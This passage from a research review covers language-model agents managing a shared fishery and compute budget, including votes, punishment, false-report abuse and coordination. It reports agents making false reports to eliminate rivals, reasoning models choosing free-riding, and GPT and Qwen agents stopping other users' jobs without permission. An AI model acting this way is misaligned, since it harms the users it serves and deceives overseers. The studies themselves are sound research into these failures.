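Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this but are not a direct test of it. Their simpler, rule-based agents copied strategies outright, whereas the language-model villagers only read about their peers and decided for themselves what to do. A neutral control would shuffle the reported earnings, so that villagers saw real strategies with the wrong payoffs. This would separate the effect of copying success from the effect of seeing what others do.

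Copying could favour restraint if agents also looked at other groups when choosing whom to copy, as in the Pemba model. Competition between groups might also favour restraint without any copying. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents in a tournament cooperated more within their own groups when they played one another repeatedly and their groups also competed. The agents may have been responding directly to the contest, and the result doesn't show that more cooperative strategies would spread.

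### What a vote changes

A villager choosing its own effort gains by fishing harder than its neighbours. Voting on a rule for everybody removes that advantage, because the villager is choosing between a lake where all hold back and one where nobody does. In the ten-user lake with a stock of 50, each user can take 1.25 units a step indefinitely. If everyone takes 2.5, the fish run out within four steps and each user gets less than 9 units in total. Even a selfish user who plans more than a few steps ahead should therefore vote for the limit.

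Agents can also revise the rule as they learn about the lake. In an example with fast-growing fish, villagers running DeepSeek-R1 first proposed that everyone fish at full effort. By round 10 they were proposing an effort of 0.6. Villagers running GPT-4o reached the same figure around round 30.

The vote doesn't bind anyone, though. Each villager reads the rule and then chooses its own effort, so the rule works only if the villagers obey it or punish those who don't. A villager that ignored a limit while the others obeyed it would catch more than they did, and the problem of imitation would return.

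### Who pays for punishment

Greed spreads when greedy agents earn more than their peers and are copied, but a large enough penalty can make them earn less. Gupta and colleagues tested this with their rule-based agents, which could fine anyone who caught more than the agreed limit. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish disappeared faster.

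But punishing others usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. In the ten-user lake, a user that doubles its share gains 1 unit a step and reduces each other user's payoff by 0.125. Suppose that any user can give up 1 unit to fine another user 3. One fine every three steps is enough to cancel the gain from greed. If the first fine makes the greedy user stop, the punisher needs at least eight steps to recover its unit. The other eight restrained users get the same benefit without giving up anything.

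Restrained users who leave punishment to others therefore get higher payoffs than those who punish, and payoff-biased copying spreads their strategy. Researchers call this strategy second-order free-riding. Once few users punish, greedy users do better again. The problem matters less when greed is rare, because punishers then have few users to punish and give up little.

Gupta and colleagues' model includes a loss to the punisher, but their listed settings fix it at zero. Their rule-based results therefore show that punishment can protect a resource when punishers lose nothing by it, but not that agents would keep punishing at a loss to themselves.

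The evidence on whether language models will pay to sustain cooperation is mixed. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to sanction one another. Contribution rates were 69–94% for ordinary models but only 27–63% for reasoning models, which explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding costly punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, although it raises cooperation among people.

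Agents that design their own rules may avoid costly punishment, in which the punisher gives up some of its own payoff. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their society should adopt. In 30 runs, they never proposed costly punishment between members. They did propose penalties, but ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. An evolutionary search over possible rules, by contrast, produced one that used costly punishment between peers.

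### Reports against rivals

An outside authority can take on the burden of punishing, but agents may then use it against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three competitive settings, including a lake with 3,000 fish and 4 to 20 agents. Agents could report one another for breaking rules, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

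Half of the agents were bad actors. Some were models the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code. The researchers prompted others to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system.

At the lake, the specially trained bad actors mostly reported real violations. This was probably in their own interest, since removing a heavy harvester leaves more fish. Agents told to win by any means made so many false reports that most agents were removed within three rounds. Punishing a rival had no downside for the punisher and could benefit it, much like using the time-out beam in the apple game.

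Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. A small language model could check each report before anyone was removed. The system could also remove agents whose reports failed the check, but this punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate lies. The other remedies gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f is the number that failed. Reports from agents with low reputations carried less weight. An agent starts at 0.67 and drops to 0.50 after one false report, but it can repair the damage with a few accurate ones. In the strictest version, each false report counts for more than the last. If the first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction and the second adds 6, two false reports reduce the reputation to 0.17.

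The table shows how well each system singled out rule-breakers for removal at the lake. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| What happens after a report | Bad actors trained on harmful material | Told to win | Given hints about abuse | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
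| Reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

No system was best in all 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, but reputation with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of them. It is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

These systems avoid second-order free-riding because agents lose nothing by reporting honestly and the operator funds the checks. They therefore need an operator. The scores measure which agents were removed, not how many fish were left, and removing agents can save fish simply by reducing the number of harvesters. Agents did not copy one another's strategies in these simulations, so the results don't show whether honest reporting would spread.

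### One agent per user or one for everybody

Votes and penalties are ways to coordinate agents that work for different users. An alternative is to give all the users a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared the two arrangements in four settings where users' requests conflicted: a computing budget, a queue for changes to shared software, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

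The computing budget is closest to a shared resource. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and together the jobs needed more than the budget allowed. Paliskara and colleagues scored each arrangement by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible plan:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
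| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Inactivity and waste were bigger problems than greed. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also wasted much of the budget on jobs they never finished. An idle agent uses little of a shared resource, but simply failing to act isn't restraint. The budget also didn't regrow, so nobody could benefit later from what an agent left unused.

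Separate agents can do much better if something coordinates them. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, and when they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent serving everybody. Much of the teams' original shortfall therefore came from missing priorities and poor follow-through, not from the number of agents.

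Users did not copy one another in this study, but the results suggest that the effects of copying would depend on how they judged success. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If operators copied the teams with the best joint scores, they could spread agents that interfere with other users' jobs.
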